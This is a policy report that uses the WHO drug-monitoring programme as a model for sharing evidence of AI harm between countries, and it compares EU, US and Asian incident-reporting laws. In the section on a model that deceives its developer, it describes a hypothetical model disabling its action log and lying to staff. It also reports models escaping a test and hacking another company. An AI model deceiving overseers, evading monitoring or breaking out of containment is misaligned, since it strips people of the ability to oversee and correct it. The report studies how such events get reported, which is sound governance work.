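# Shared drug-safety databases as a model for exchanging evidence of AI harm between countries

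## What the WHO drug monitoring programme is and why it is compared with AI

The World Health Organization (WHO) Programme for International Drug Monitoring lets national medicines authorities share reports of suspected harm from medicines and vaccines. It began in 1968 with ten countries and now has more than 170 members. Each member has a national centre that collects reports within the country and sends them to a shared database, VigiBase. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), a Swedish non-profit foundation, runs the database for WHO, and its staff search the reports for previously unrecognised harms. When they find one, they tell the members, including those with too few reports to detect it themselves.

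Governments face a similar problem with AI. A few countries can test an advanced AI model before its release, but most have to base their decisions on tests that someone else ran. Some harms will appear only once the model is in use, perhaps in a country that cannot examine it. The WHO programme is a working example of how states can pool evidence about a product that is already on the market. It is harder to say how far the example applies to AI, because a model differs from a drug in ways that affect nearly every step of the process.

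### Why drug trials miss some harms

Before a medicine goes on sale, its manufacturer tests it in clinical trials and a regulator reviews the results. According to WHO's *What is Pharmacovigilance?*, trials follow a relatively small number of selected people for a short time, and certain side effects may emerge only when a more varied population, including people with other diseases, has used the product for long enough. Pharmacovigilance is the field that deals with these gaps by detecting, assessing, understanding and preventing harm from medicines and vaccines.

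Drug trials can be too small to reveal rare side effects. Suppose that a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 people who take it, and that 3,000 people take it in trials. The chance that none of them suffers liver failure is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74%. For a 95% chance of seeing even one case, the manufacturer would need roughly 30,000 participants, and one case would prove little because livers also fail for other reasons. Once two million patients take the drug, the same rate produces about 200 cases, and somebody could notice a pattern if the reports are collected in one place.

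More participants would not fix the other weaknesses. If investigators exclude pregnant women, a trial of any size will not reveal harm to unborn children. A reaction that takes five years to develop will not show up in a one-year trial.

### From thalidomide to Uppsala

Thalidomide showed how much harm these gaps could cause. Companies marketed the sedative in 46 countries, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe limb malformations in an estimated 10,000 to 12,000 babies, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*. In 1963 WHO's member states responded by adopting resolution WHA16.36 at the World Health Assembly, their annual decision-making meeting. According to WHO's *Networks*, the resolution asked for "a systematic collection of information on serious adverse drug reactions", above all after a medicine has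 reached the public.

The programme began five years later as a pilot project among countries that already had national reporting systems. *Global Pharmaceutical Regulation* lists the ten founders: Australia, Canada, Czechoslovakia, West Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. None was from Africa, Latin America or mainland Asia.

In 1978 the operational work moved to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden, under an agreement between WHO and the Swedish government. WHO kept the tasks that need an intergovernmental body. It hosts the network, develops norms and guidelines, appoints expert advisory committees and trains national staff. UMC does the daily work on the reports and maintains the software and terminology that members use to exchange them. UMC's chief executive answers to its board, and WHO and Sweden each appoint three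 of the board's members.

According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Scientifically and financially independent* (2021), the foundation is funded by selling pharmacovigilance products and services and takes no other outside money except grants for specific projects. This shields the programme from WHO's shrinking budget, but it also makes a public safety function depend on commercial sales. Anyone copying the arrangement for AI would have to consider this, because a new body would have nothing to sell at first.

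In each member country, the health ministry or another authority sets up a national centre, which gathers reports and deals with WHO on drug safety. Members must send their reports to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) at least every quarter, preferably more often. In return, they can search VigiBase, use UMC's tools and hear early, sometimes informally, about possible problems, according to UMC's *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*. UMC can tell a government that a drug may damage the liver, but only the national authority can change the label or take the drug off the market.

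### Members, reporting countries and reports

The programme's members cover about 99% of the world's population, according to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*. In November 2023, the St Vincent and the Grenadines Ministry of Health reported that 178 countries belonged to the programme, 156 as full members and 22 as associates. By 2026, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre put the number at more than 180 countries and regions.

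A country can belong to the programme without having contributed to the database. *VigiBase* (2026), a profile of the database in the journal *Drug Safety*, counts reports from more than 160 countries at the end of 2024. Associate membership gives a state a place in the network while it builds up its own system. Belize, with about 400,000 inhabitants, joined as an associate in 2020 and became a full member in June 2026. The improvement that counted most, according to PAHO's *Belize Achieves Full Membership in the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* (2026), was in its ability to exchange data with other systems. (PAHO is the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional arm.)

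Belize also shows why a small state would take part. If one inhabitant in a hundred took the drug with the 1-in-10,000 liver reaction, Belize could expect only 0.4 cases, so its national centre could do everything right for years and never detect the problem.

*Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) gives VigiBase's size at the end of 2025 as 42.4 million reports, or 39.5 million after removing probable duplicates. About 70% of the reports had arrived within the previous ten years. *Global Pharmacovigilance* (Romanov, Baidikova and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher total of 45 million, with 3.5 million reports added in 2025. The totals probably differ because the two groups counted on different dates and treated duplicates differently. Roughly four in five reports concern medicines and the rest vaccines.

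These figures count reports of suspected injuries, and many of the suspicions turn out to be wrong. Romanov and colleagues point out that a rise in reports about a drug may mean that more people are taking it, or that the reporting system is working well.

In May 2026 the World Health Assembly adopted resolution WHA79.11, the Assembly's first substantive update to the political mandate for drug monitoring since 1963. Member states committed to modernising their national systems, incorporating reports from patients and working together more closely across borders, according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*. They also endorsed AI as a tool for finding safety problems in drug data.

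The resolution states that many developing countries contribute a disproportionately small share of the world's safety data, which results in "populations being unequally protected against adverse events". Fixing this depends on goodwill, since the Assembly's resolutions do not bind governments or come with funding, according to Health Policy Watch. WHO is due to report on progress in 2028, 2030 and 2032. The United States, the largest single source of reports in recent years, did not attend the 2026 Assembly, the first it has ever missed.

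### One suspected reaction, from a clinic to a foreign warning

The following case is invented, but it takes the route that a real one would take.

A doctor in a small country sees a 58-year-old woman with jaundice who started a new tablet for joint pain three weeks earlier. Tests for hepatitis come back negative, the doctor stops the tablet, and the patient recovers. The doctor suspects the drug and fills in a form for the national drug-safety centre. The form becomes a structured record of one suspected harm, called an individual case safety report.

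Staff at the national centre translate the doctor's words into standard codes for the drug and the reaction, so that a computer elsewhere can match the report with others. They have no other case of liver injury with this tablet and no reason to act on a single case. They send the report to Uppsala with the rest of that quarter's batch.

In VigiBase it joins eleven similar reports from seven other countries. UMC's screening picks out the combination because the tablet and liver injury now appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Specialists then read the twelve reports. They set aside those of two patients who drank heavily and a third who was taking another drug with known effects on the liver. The remaining nine look alike, and in several of them the patient recovered after stopping the tablet. UMC now has a safety signal, which is information suggesting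 that a product may cause a new or incompletely known harm. A signal calls for further investigation but is well short of proof.

UMC sends the signal to the national centres. In one country, no doctor has ever reported such a case, so the regulator could not have identified the risk from its own records. After receiving the signal, it asks the manufacturer for data and adds liver injury to the warnings in the package leaflet. A neighbouring regulator reads the same message and decides to wait.

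If the doctor had been too busy to fill in the form, or had left out the date the woman started taking the tablet, the specialists in Uppsala would have had one fewer useful report. When there are so few reports, a single one can determine whether anyone investigates.

### AI evaluations and the states that rely on them

A pre-deployment evaluation, which tests an AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before release, is the closest equivalent to a clinical trial. Developers do much of this testing themselves, but some governments have also set up public bodies for it, such as the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom. In this report, an "evaluating institute" is a public body whose evaluation another country depends on, and a "relying state" is the country that bases its decisions on the result.

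Small medicines regulators often give weight to a larger regulator's assessment instead of repeating the work. This practice is called reliance, and WHO's *The global smart pharmacovigilance strategy* includes it among the mechanisms that countries should put in place. A regulator that relies on a foreign approval can still learn from VigiBase what happened to patients afterwards. The programme is interesting for AI because it lets countries share follow-up evidence even when they rely on others' assessments.

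An evaluation describes one version of a model under test conditions. The behaviour users see depends on the trained model, the standing instructions a company gives it, the filters around it and the tools it can use, such as web search. A developer can change any of these after the evaluation without renaming the product. Testers also have limited time and test only certain tasks and languages.

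Suppose an institute tests a model with several thousand questions in English and finds its advice on chemicals acceptable. A ministry of agriculture in another country reads the result and approves an advice service for farmers that uses the same model. The service works in a local language and searches the web. It gives a farmer a pesticide dose ten times too high, and the farmer falls ill. The institute made no mistake, since it never tested that language or service. But the ministry relied on the evaluation beyond its limits, perhaps without knowing what they were.

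The farmer's poisoning is an AI incident, meaning an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Some definitions also include near misses, and the laws that require companies to report incidents differ on what counts as one.

When ten countries rely on one institute to test the model, they all miss whatever it misses, whereas they would probably overlook different things if each ran its own tests. An incident in one country is therefore direct evidence of a gap in the other nine, which is a good reason to share it. An old case report about a tablet stays useful because the tablet has the same active ingredient in every country and from one year to the next. A report about an AI model, however, may describe a version that its developer has already replaced, or a fault in the farmers' service that no other country has installed. Shared reports would help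 the countries that rely on the institute only if they included enough detail about the system to show whether either of these was the case.

### Algorithmovigilance

People have applied ideas from drug safety to AI since at least 2021, when Peter Embi, an American specialist in medical informatics, introduced the word "algorithmovigilance" in a commentary in *JAMA Network Open*. His definition closely follows WHO's definition of pharmacovigilance but replaces medicines with health care algorithms. He was concerned with whether these algorithms keep working after a hospital installs them and whether they work equally well for different groups of patients.

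Balendran and colleagues took the comparison further in *Algorithmovigilance, Lessons From Pharmacovigilance* (2024). They observe that incidents after deployment are fairly common despite all the attention to evaluation, and discuss which drug-safety concepts could help with monitoring AI in health care. They expect some of these concepts to be useful in other fields too.

Both proposals are about health care, where an AI tool often works inside institutions that already keep patient records and report drug reactions. The pesticide advice in the example above would reach a farmer by telephone, with no clinic involved and no obvious person to fill in the form. Neither proposal covers exchange between countries, which in the drug system lets a country such as Belize learn of a harm it has never seen.

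## Who must report harm, and what has to be reported

### Reporting a suspected drug reaction

The doctor who stopped the joint-pain tablet only suspected that it had injured the patient's liver, but that was enough to report it. Clinicians report harm they think a medicine may have caused, and specialists work out later whether they were right. If the rules required proof first, doctors would report very little, because one case rarely proves that a medicine caused the harm.

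Manufacturers have stricter duties than doctors. In the United States, these duties date from Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that killed more than 100 people after its maker sold it without safety testing. According to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025), Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to provide evidence of safety before selling a drug. In 1962 it required them to also report adverse reactions after a drug was on sale. American doctors and patients may report adverse reactions but do not have to, and the law protects health workers who do from civil liability.

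A company that learns of a serious reaction to its drug usually has 15 days to report it. In the United States, this deadline applies to serious reactions that the drug's label does not already mention. In the European Union, it applies to all serious reactions, and companies have 90 days to report non-serious ones. Serious reactions include death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects, so one patient's hospital admission can be enough to require a report. Under American rules, a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, which removes one reason for a company not to report.

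### How many reactions go unreported

Most suspected drug reactions never reach a national centre. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, British drug-safety researchers, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006). The studies compared the reactions researchers found through intensive searches, for example of hospital records, with those reported to the authorities. In the median study, an estimated 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Among studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

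If 94% of cases go unreported, the 200 liver failures among two million patients in the earlier example would produce about 12 reports, which may still be enough to start an investigation. But the share of cases that goes unreported differs between drugs and over time, so multiplying the reports by 17 won't reliably give the true number. The review is also twenty years old, and VigiBase has received most of its reports since then.

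Researchers can calculate such a rate only if they have an independent count of the harm. For drugs, they can search patient records, which list each patient's medicines. A clinic that treated the farmer from the pesticide example would record the poisoning but probably not the telephone service that recommended the dose. It would therefore be hard even to estimate how much AI harm goes unreported.

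### The European Union's two duties

Among the AI laws, the European Union's AI Act is the most similar to the rules for drug companies. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to report any serious incident to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred. High-risk systems include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment.

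Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set the Act's definition beside several others. A serious incident must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

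Providers have 2 days to report disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report most other incidents. They must report as soon as they have established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, which is a somewhat higher bar than a doctor's suspicion. They can send an incomplete report and add to it later. The European Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 gives misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as examples of malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*.

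Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably binds almost nobody yet. In 2026 the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amended Article 113 postpones the sections that define and regulate high-risk systems until December 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement does not mention Article 73, but a duty on providers of high-risk systems has little to apply to until the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in force.

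A separate duty already applies to the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and coding assistants. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required them to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports. The deadlines largely match those in Article 73, but the Code adds a 5-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which anyone would need to run a copy).

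The Digital Omnibus also changed where some reports go. A company that developed both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model inside it will generally report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Office must then inform the member state where the company or its legal representative is based. If such a developer is American, has its representative in Ireland, and its system harms someone in Portugal, the amendment requires the Office to inform Ireland. It does not mention informing Portugal, which may have to learn of the harm some other way even though it is in the EU.

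### American and Asian laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident", which Sidhu and colleagues quote from the law:

- Someone obtains, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
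- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

An analysis by the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This threshold is far higher than the one drug companies face, where one patient's hospitalization can be enough. A single injury can count under SB 53, but only if it followed from the misuse of weights or a loss of control, so an ordinary mistake by a model that injures one person does not count.

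Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable public-safety authority within 24 hours, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025).

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a safety incident as California. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version required the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour reporting deadline. The law is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three states.

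China acted earlier, with a different aim. Its 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to provide a channel for users' complaints and to report "illegal content" to the government, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). A chatbot answer that recommends a dangerous dose of pesticide is not obviously illegal content, so companies may not have to report it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. This is a weaker requirement than having to report each incident by a deadline.

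### A model that deceives its developer

Suppose a company uses its own new model to write software. One night the model switches off the log of its actions and tells the staff that the log is still running. An engineer notices the next morning, and nobody has been harmed.

In California this could be a critical safety incident, since the model deceived its developer to escape monitoring. The developer would have to report it if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it did. If the engineers had staged the situation to see whether the model would deceive them, the developer would not have to report it.

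The EU's definition requires harm that has actually happened, and switching off a log injures nobody and disrupts no critical infrastructure. The same behaviour by the same model can therefore be reportable in California but not in Europe. If the model had also copied its own weights to an outside server, the Code of Practice would treat the copying as a cybersecurity breach, and the developer would have 5 days to report it.

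In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Even California's law, SB 53, did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definition suggests why, since a break-in at another company injures nobody, falls well short of a catastrophe and need not involve deceiving the developer. Legislators had listed the events they could imagine, and a serious event they had not listed happened within a year. After the hack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

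### A harmed user in a country without a reporting law

The farmer who fell ill after following the wrong pesticide dose lives in a country with no AI reporting law. The table compares the reporting duties that the farmer's case and the deceptive model would trigger elsewhere.

| Duty | Deadline | A model deceives its developer and nobody is harmed | A farmer in another country falls ill after wrong advice |
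|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | 2, 10 or 15 days | No report | No report |
| EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | No report, unless it is also a serious cybersecurity breach | Unclear |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Report, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No report |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours | Same as California | No report |

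Article 73 requires reports to go to the member state where the incident occurred, so it provides no recipient for reports of incidents outside the EU. Even if the farmer were in Spain, Article 73 would probably not cover the case, because the Act's list of high-risk purposes does not include advice on pesticides. Article 55 might apply if the illness was serious, since the definition of a serious incident does not say where the victim must live. But the developer would have to hear about the case first, and its report would go to European authorities, who have no stated duty to tell the farmer's government.

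SB 53 covers incidents outside California. If a developer lost control of a model and someone died in Kenya, the developer would have to report it. A single poisoning caused by a model's bad advice does not qualify. Many such poisonings might not either, because the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, a copy of the law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation).

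A foreign government would learn little even about incidents that qualify. A developer's report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the text at Counsel Stack, a legal database. These reports are exempt from California's public-records law, but the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in January 2027. A ministry that depends on a model could hardly tell from such a summary whether that model was involved. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that how California implements the law will affect AI governance around the world, and the content of these summaries is one example.

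### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

The laws differ in more than their definitions. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and pharmaceuticals, and identified seven choices that anyone designing a system has to make:

- the goal, which can be learning how to prevent harm or holding someone accountable for it
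- who sends reports and who receives them
- whether the system covers safety, security or rights
- how far a risk must have developed, from a hazard through a near miss to actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether the recipient, or anyone else, knows who the reporter is
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, publishing it, carrying out an audit or taking regulatory action

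The goal of a reporting system affects most of the other choices in its design. Pilots who fear losing their licence will not volunteer their mistakes to the agency that can revoke it. The American aviation regulator therefore asked NASA, which has no power over airlines, to run its voluntary reporting system. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone, with some exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

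American railways copied the design with much less success. NASA ran the railway system too, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it did not work. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join than the railways were, because the developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of aviation's other voluntary programmes also depend on labour unions, which the AI industry mostly lacks.

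A system for reporting AI harm that is meant to help relying states would mainly aim at learning. SB 53 and Article 73 suit accountability better, because they send reports to public authorities that can enforce the law or that work beside those that do. A company might send such an authority only what the law requires. The drug system avoids part of this conflict between learning and accountability by collecting reports both from manufacturers, which are required to report, and from doctors, who have little to fear from reporting to a national centre.

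### Mandatory reports for severe harm, voluntary reports for the rest

Gailmard and colleagues propose a similar combination for AI. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by a model and security breaches. Developers, businesses and users could report less severe harm voluntarily. Legislators would let the responsible agencies update the mandatory list, and the agencies would widen it where necessary as they gained experience. The proposal draws on 21 studies of American reporting systems and a comparison of 11 of them.

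A working group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended much the same in the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). SB 53 adopted only part of the idea. Members of the public can send reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but only about the same critical safety incidents that developers must report, which excludes lesser injuries to users.

The argument for keeping the mandatory list short is that if companies have to report every odd response, staff may miss the dangerous ones among thousands of trivial reports. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, a duty that brought in 10 harmful incidents a year would also bring in as many as 3,000 near misses, which could swamp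 a small office.

This is a strong objection if officials have to read every report. VigiBase holds more than 40 million drug reports, and the drug system can accept a great deal of noise in them because computers search them and specialists read only the groups that stand out. An AI system would need a similar way of sorting reports before a broad duty to report became workable. Its operators would also need to know how many people use each model because, as Gailmard and colleagues point out, the size of a risk cannot be worked out from incident counts alone. Twenty reports are alarming for a service with 500 users but may mean very little for one with 500 million.

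Narrow duties have the opposite problem, because companies don't have to report whatever falls outside them. Some American states used to exempt encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, so companies did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key and could read the data. After states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite. Changing the definition affected how companies behaved as well as how many incidents the authorities heard about.

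Combining mandatory and voluntary reporting deals with most of the noise but can miss serious harm to individuals. If an AI system's mistake puts someone in hospital, the harm is serious but too small in scale for SB 53, so it would be reported only if someone volunteered to do so. Drug law requires the company to report this kind of case, and the evidence on under-reporting shows how many cases are missed when reporting is left to busy people. There is a good argument for requiring AI developers, too, to report serious injury to even one person once they have reason to suspect their system. Gailmard and colleagues would start with a narrower list. That makes sense for an authority with few staff, but the authority would then receive very little of the information that relying states need most.

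### What developers see and what only users notice

A company can report only the harm it learns about. According to Sidhu and colleagues, developers monitor their systems in several layers. Automated filters check users' inputs and the model's answers in real time. Suspicious exchanges go through slower, more thorough checks, and other software periodically reviews stored logs for problems the filters missed.

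Logs are good for spotting patterns across many users, such as two hundred accounts asking for help with the same cyberattack, which the developer can see and no single user can. They are much worse for tracing consequences. In the farmer's case, the log would contain a polite question about a crop and a confident answer with a number ten times too high. Nothing in the exchange looks like abuse, and the log would not record the harm because it happened later, in a field.

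The relevant records may also belong to several companies. The developer knows which version of the model answered, while the company that runs the advice service knows what instructions it gave the model and which web pages the model consulted. The farmer knows what happened next. If the service runs an openly released model on its own computers, the developer may have no record of the conversation.

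Automated monitoring misses many faults, even technical ones. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. These were failures in running the services, which companies have strong reasons to detect quickly. The figure does not measure harm to users, but monitors would probably miss a larger share of those harms, because a service that is working normally can still give a wrong answer.

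Companies therefore need to hear from users, but some don't say publicly how users can contact them. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of 11 developers. Six explicitly described reporting channels: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA described a way to trace outputs or problems after other companies build the model into their own products. The comparison covers only what the frameworks disclose, so some developers may do more in practice.

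Other industries have found it useful to collect reports from several groups. In the United States, most reports of aircraft hitting birds or other animals come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of all the reports and add details to another 7% that others have already sent, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. An equivalent system for AI would collect reports from developers, the businesses that use their models and the people affected, and match reports about the same event.

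People rarely complain to governments first. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. The farmer would most likely call the advice service. None of the American or European reporting duties described here would clearly require a service in the farmer's country to pass the complaint on to the model's developer or any government.

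## Recording cases in a form that other countries can use

Even if somebody passes the farmer's complaint on, a government abroad still has to work out which product was involved and whether it has had similar cases. Drug-safety staff have faced both problems since 1968 and handle them mainly with standard fields and codes.

### The parts of a drug case report

A valid drug report needs four elements: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and a suspected reaction. The reporter does not have to name the patient, because initials, an age or a sex is enough to show that a real person fell ill. For example, a doctor could report that a 58-year-old woman developed jaundice after taking a tablet for joint pain. Requiring so little information lets doctors report quickly, but these four facts are rarely enough to judge whether the tablet caused the jaundice.

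National centres exchange reports in an electronic format called E2B, which regulators and drug companies developed through the International Conference on Harmonisation. E2B gives each fact a field with a fixed code. In Panajotovikj and Mestres's list, D.5 is the patient's sex, codes beginning with E describe the reaction, and codes beginning with G describe the drug. A computer in Uppsala can therefore find the patient's sex in a report from Japan without translation.

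Small formatting errors can make information disappear, as Bergvall, Norén and Lindquist (2013) show in *vigiGrade*. In 2011, American reports began to arrive with the age unit written as "years" instead of 801, which was E2B's code for years at the time. UMC's software treated the word as missing information, so VigiBase had no ages for American patients from that year on. UMC told the American regulator, and later versions of the database corrected the problem.

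### Turning a brand name and a symptom into codes

Suppose a company sells the woman's tablet as Jontavil in her country and as Morvexa in another. (Both names are invented, as are the codes below.) A computer comparing the names would find nothing in common. UMC therefore maintains WHODrug, a dictionary that held nearly 500,000 medication names in 2019. Lagerlund, Strese and colleagues (2020), in *WHODrug*, explain how its 11-character codes work:

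- The first six characters stand for the active ingredient.
- The next two stand for a variant of the ingredient, such as a particular salt.
- The last three stand for the name of the medicine.

Jontavil might be 904217-01-014 and Morvexa 904217-01-022. The first six characters match, so a search for the ingredient finds both.

When a brand name covers different ingredients in different countries, staff can use the country of sale, the strength or the form of the medicine to pick the right dictionary entry. UMC adds a medicine to the dictionary only after checking it against a reliable reference or with the company that holds the licence.

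Staff record the reaction using MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. A German doctor may write "Gelbsucht" and a Spanish one "ictericia", but both words have the same MedDRA number as "jaundice". Panajotovikj and Mestres found 24,537 different MedDRA terms for reactions in VigiBase and three American and Japanese databases, and 39% of the terms appeared in all four.

The doctor's report now contains an ingredient code and a reaction code, which match those in a German report about Morvexa and Gelbsucht. Coding still takes judgement, since one centre may choose "jaundice" where another would choose "liver injury". MedDRA groups related terms so that a search can include both.

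Lagerlund and colleagues describe several reports in VigiBase that linked panic attacks to desogestrel, a hormone in some contraceptive pills. Analysts could search for the ingredient to include reports about every product that contained it, whatever its brand name.

### Scoring how complete a report is

A correctly coded report can still leave out most of what a specialist needs. UMC measures completeness with the vigiGrade score, which starts at 1 and falls with each missing item. Three medically trained UMC experts agreed on the penalty for each item, based on how much it matters for judging whether the drug caused the reaction.

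| Missing item | Score multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Time between starting the drug and the reaction | 0.5 |
| Reason for treatment, outcome, sex, age | 0.7 for each |
| Dose, country, reporter's profession, type of report, free-text comments | 0.9 for each |

If P₁ to P₁₀ are the penalties for the ten items, and the penalty is 0 for any item that is present, the score is

C = (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − P₁₀).

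A report with none of the ten items scores 0.07. When a report lists several suspected drugs or reactions, UMC scores each drug-reaction pair and averages the results. UMC multiplies the penalties so that a single serious gap can halve the score. Subtraction would make it hard to give several items a penalty that large.

If the doctor filled in everything about the woman with jaundice except the dose, the report would score 0.9. If the doctor also left out the date she started the tablet, nobody could calculate the time to the reaction, and the score would fall to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the doctor instead gave only the year for both the tablet and the reaction, nobody could rule out that the reaction came first. The penalty for that uncertainty is 30%, so the score would be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

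The score counts only information in the structured fields, so writing "three weeks after she started" in the comments would not raise it. A specialist could still read the comment, so the score can understate what a report contains. A high score also does not mean that the drug was responsible. If a doctor records that the jaundice began before the patient took the tablet, the report gets full credit for timing, even though that timing makes the tablet an unlikely cause.

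Bergvall and colleagues call a report well documented if it scores above 0.8. Only 13% of the 3.3 million reports that VigiBase received between January 2007 and January 2012 passed, and the median score was 0.41. The figures are old, but *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa* found a similar share, 11.3%, among that country's reports for 2017. Low scores matter because warnings based on well-documented reports have tended to come sooner.

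The results from some countries are more encouraging. In Italy, 65% of reports were well documented. Only 4% of reports from patients and other non-professionals were well documented worldwide, but more than half were in Denmark and Norway. Denmark had an easy-to-use online form for patients that concentrated on the key facts.

The longer E2B form did not produce fuller reports. Of the reports in E2B, 11% were well documented, compared with 22% in the older, much shorter format it replaced. The countries with the best results contacted doctors or patients again when the first report left something out, and Italy and Spain did this with largely paper-based systems. Anyone designing a form for AI incidents should probably give more thought to who will follow up on missing information than to the number of fields.

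### The OECD's 29 criteria

The best-known international format for AI incidents comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries. For *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's classification of AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its monitor of AI incidents in the news, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit. They kept 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that covered other important details.

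Seven of the 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, information about the submitter, the severity, the type of harm and how the AI system was involved. For the last of these, the submitter can choose one or more options, such as direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act or human error. In the farmer's case, the submitter would choose direct cause if the wrong dose was the main reason for the poisoning. They could also choose overreliance, because the farmer followed the advice without checking it.

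In the OECD's framework, the name and version of the AI system are optional, as are the date, the country and the developer. A submission could therefore meet every requirement without identifying the product involved, an omission that would make a drug report invalid. The OECD wanted anybody to be able to report, and many people harmed by an AI system do not know what it runs on. Authorities can make more of the criteria mandatory, so a group of countries that wanted to exchange cases could require the name and version while still using the OECD's format.

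The OECD planned to test the framework by accepting public submissions through its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. In September 2026 the OECD still labelled the monitor a beta version and said it tracked the media automatically. Visitors can filter incidents by type of harm, the people affected, and the system's task and autonomy, all of which match criteria in the framework, but not by model or version. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's contents into 14 themes, including child safety and cyberattacks. These themes help track public attention, but a news story about a chatbot seldom identifies which version was involved.

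### A template for incomplete information

Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that handles missing information better. The first report of an incident gets an identification number that later reports refer to, so a nurse can send what she knows today and a company can add technical details next month. Reporters mark the dates, the number of people affected and the economic damage as known, estimated or unknown, because a blank field in an ordinary form could mean that nobody was hurt or that nobody checked.

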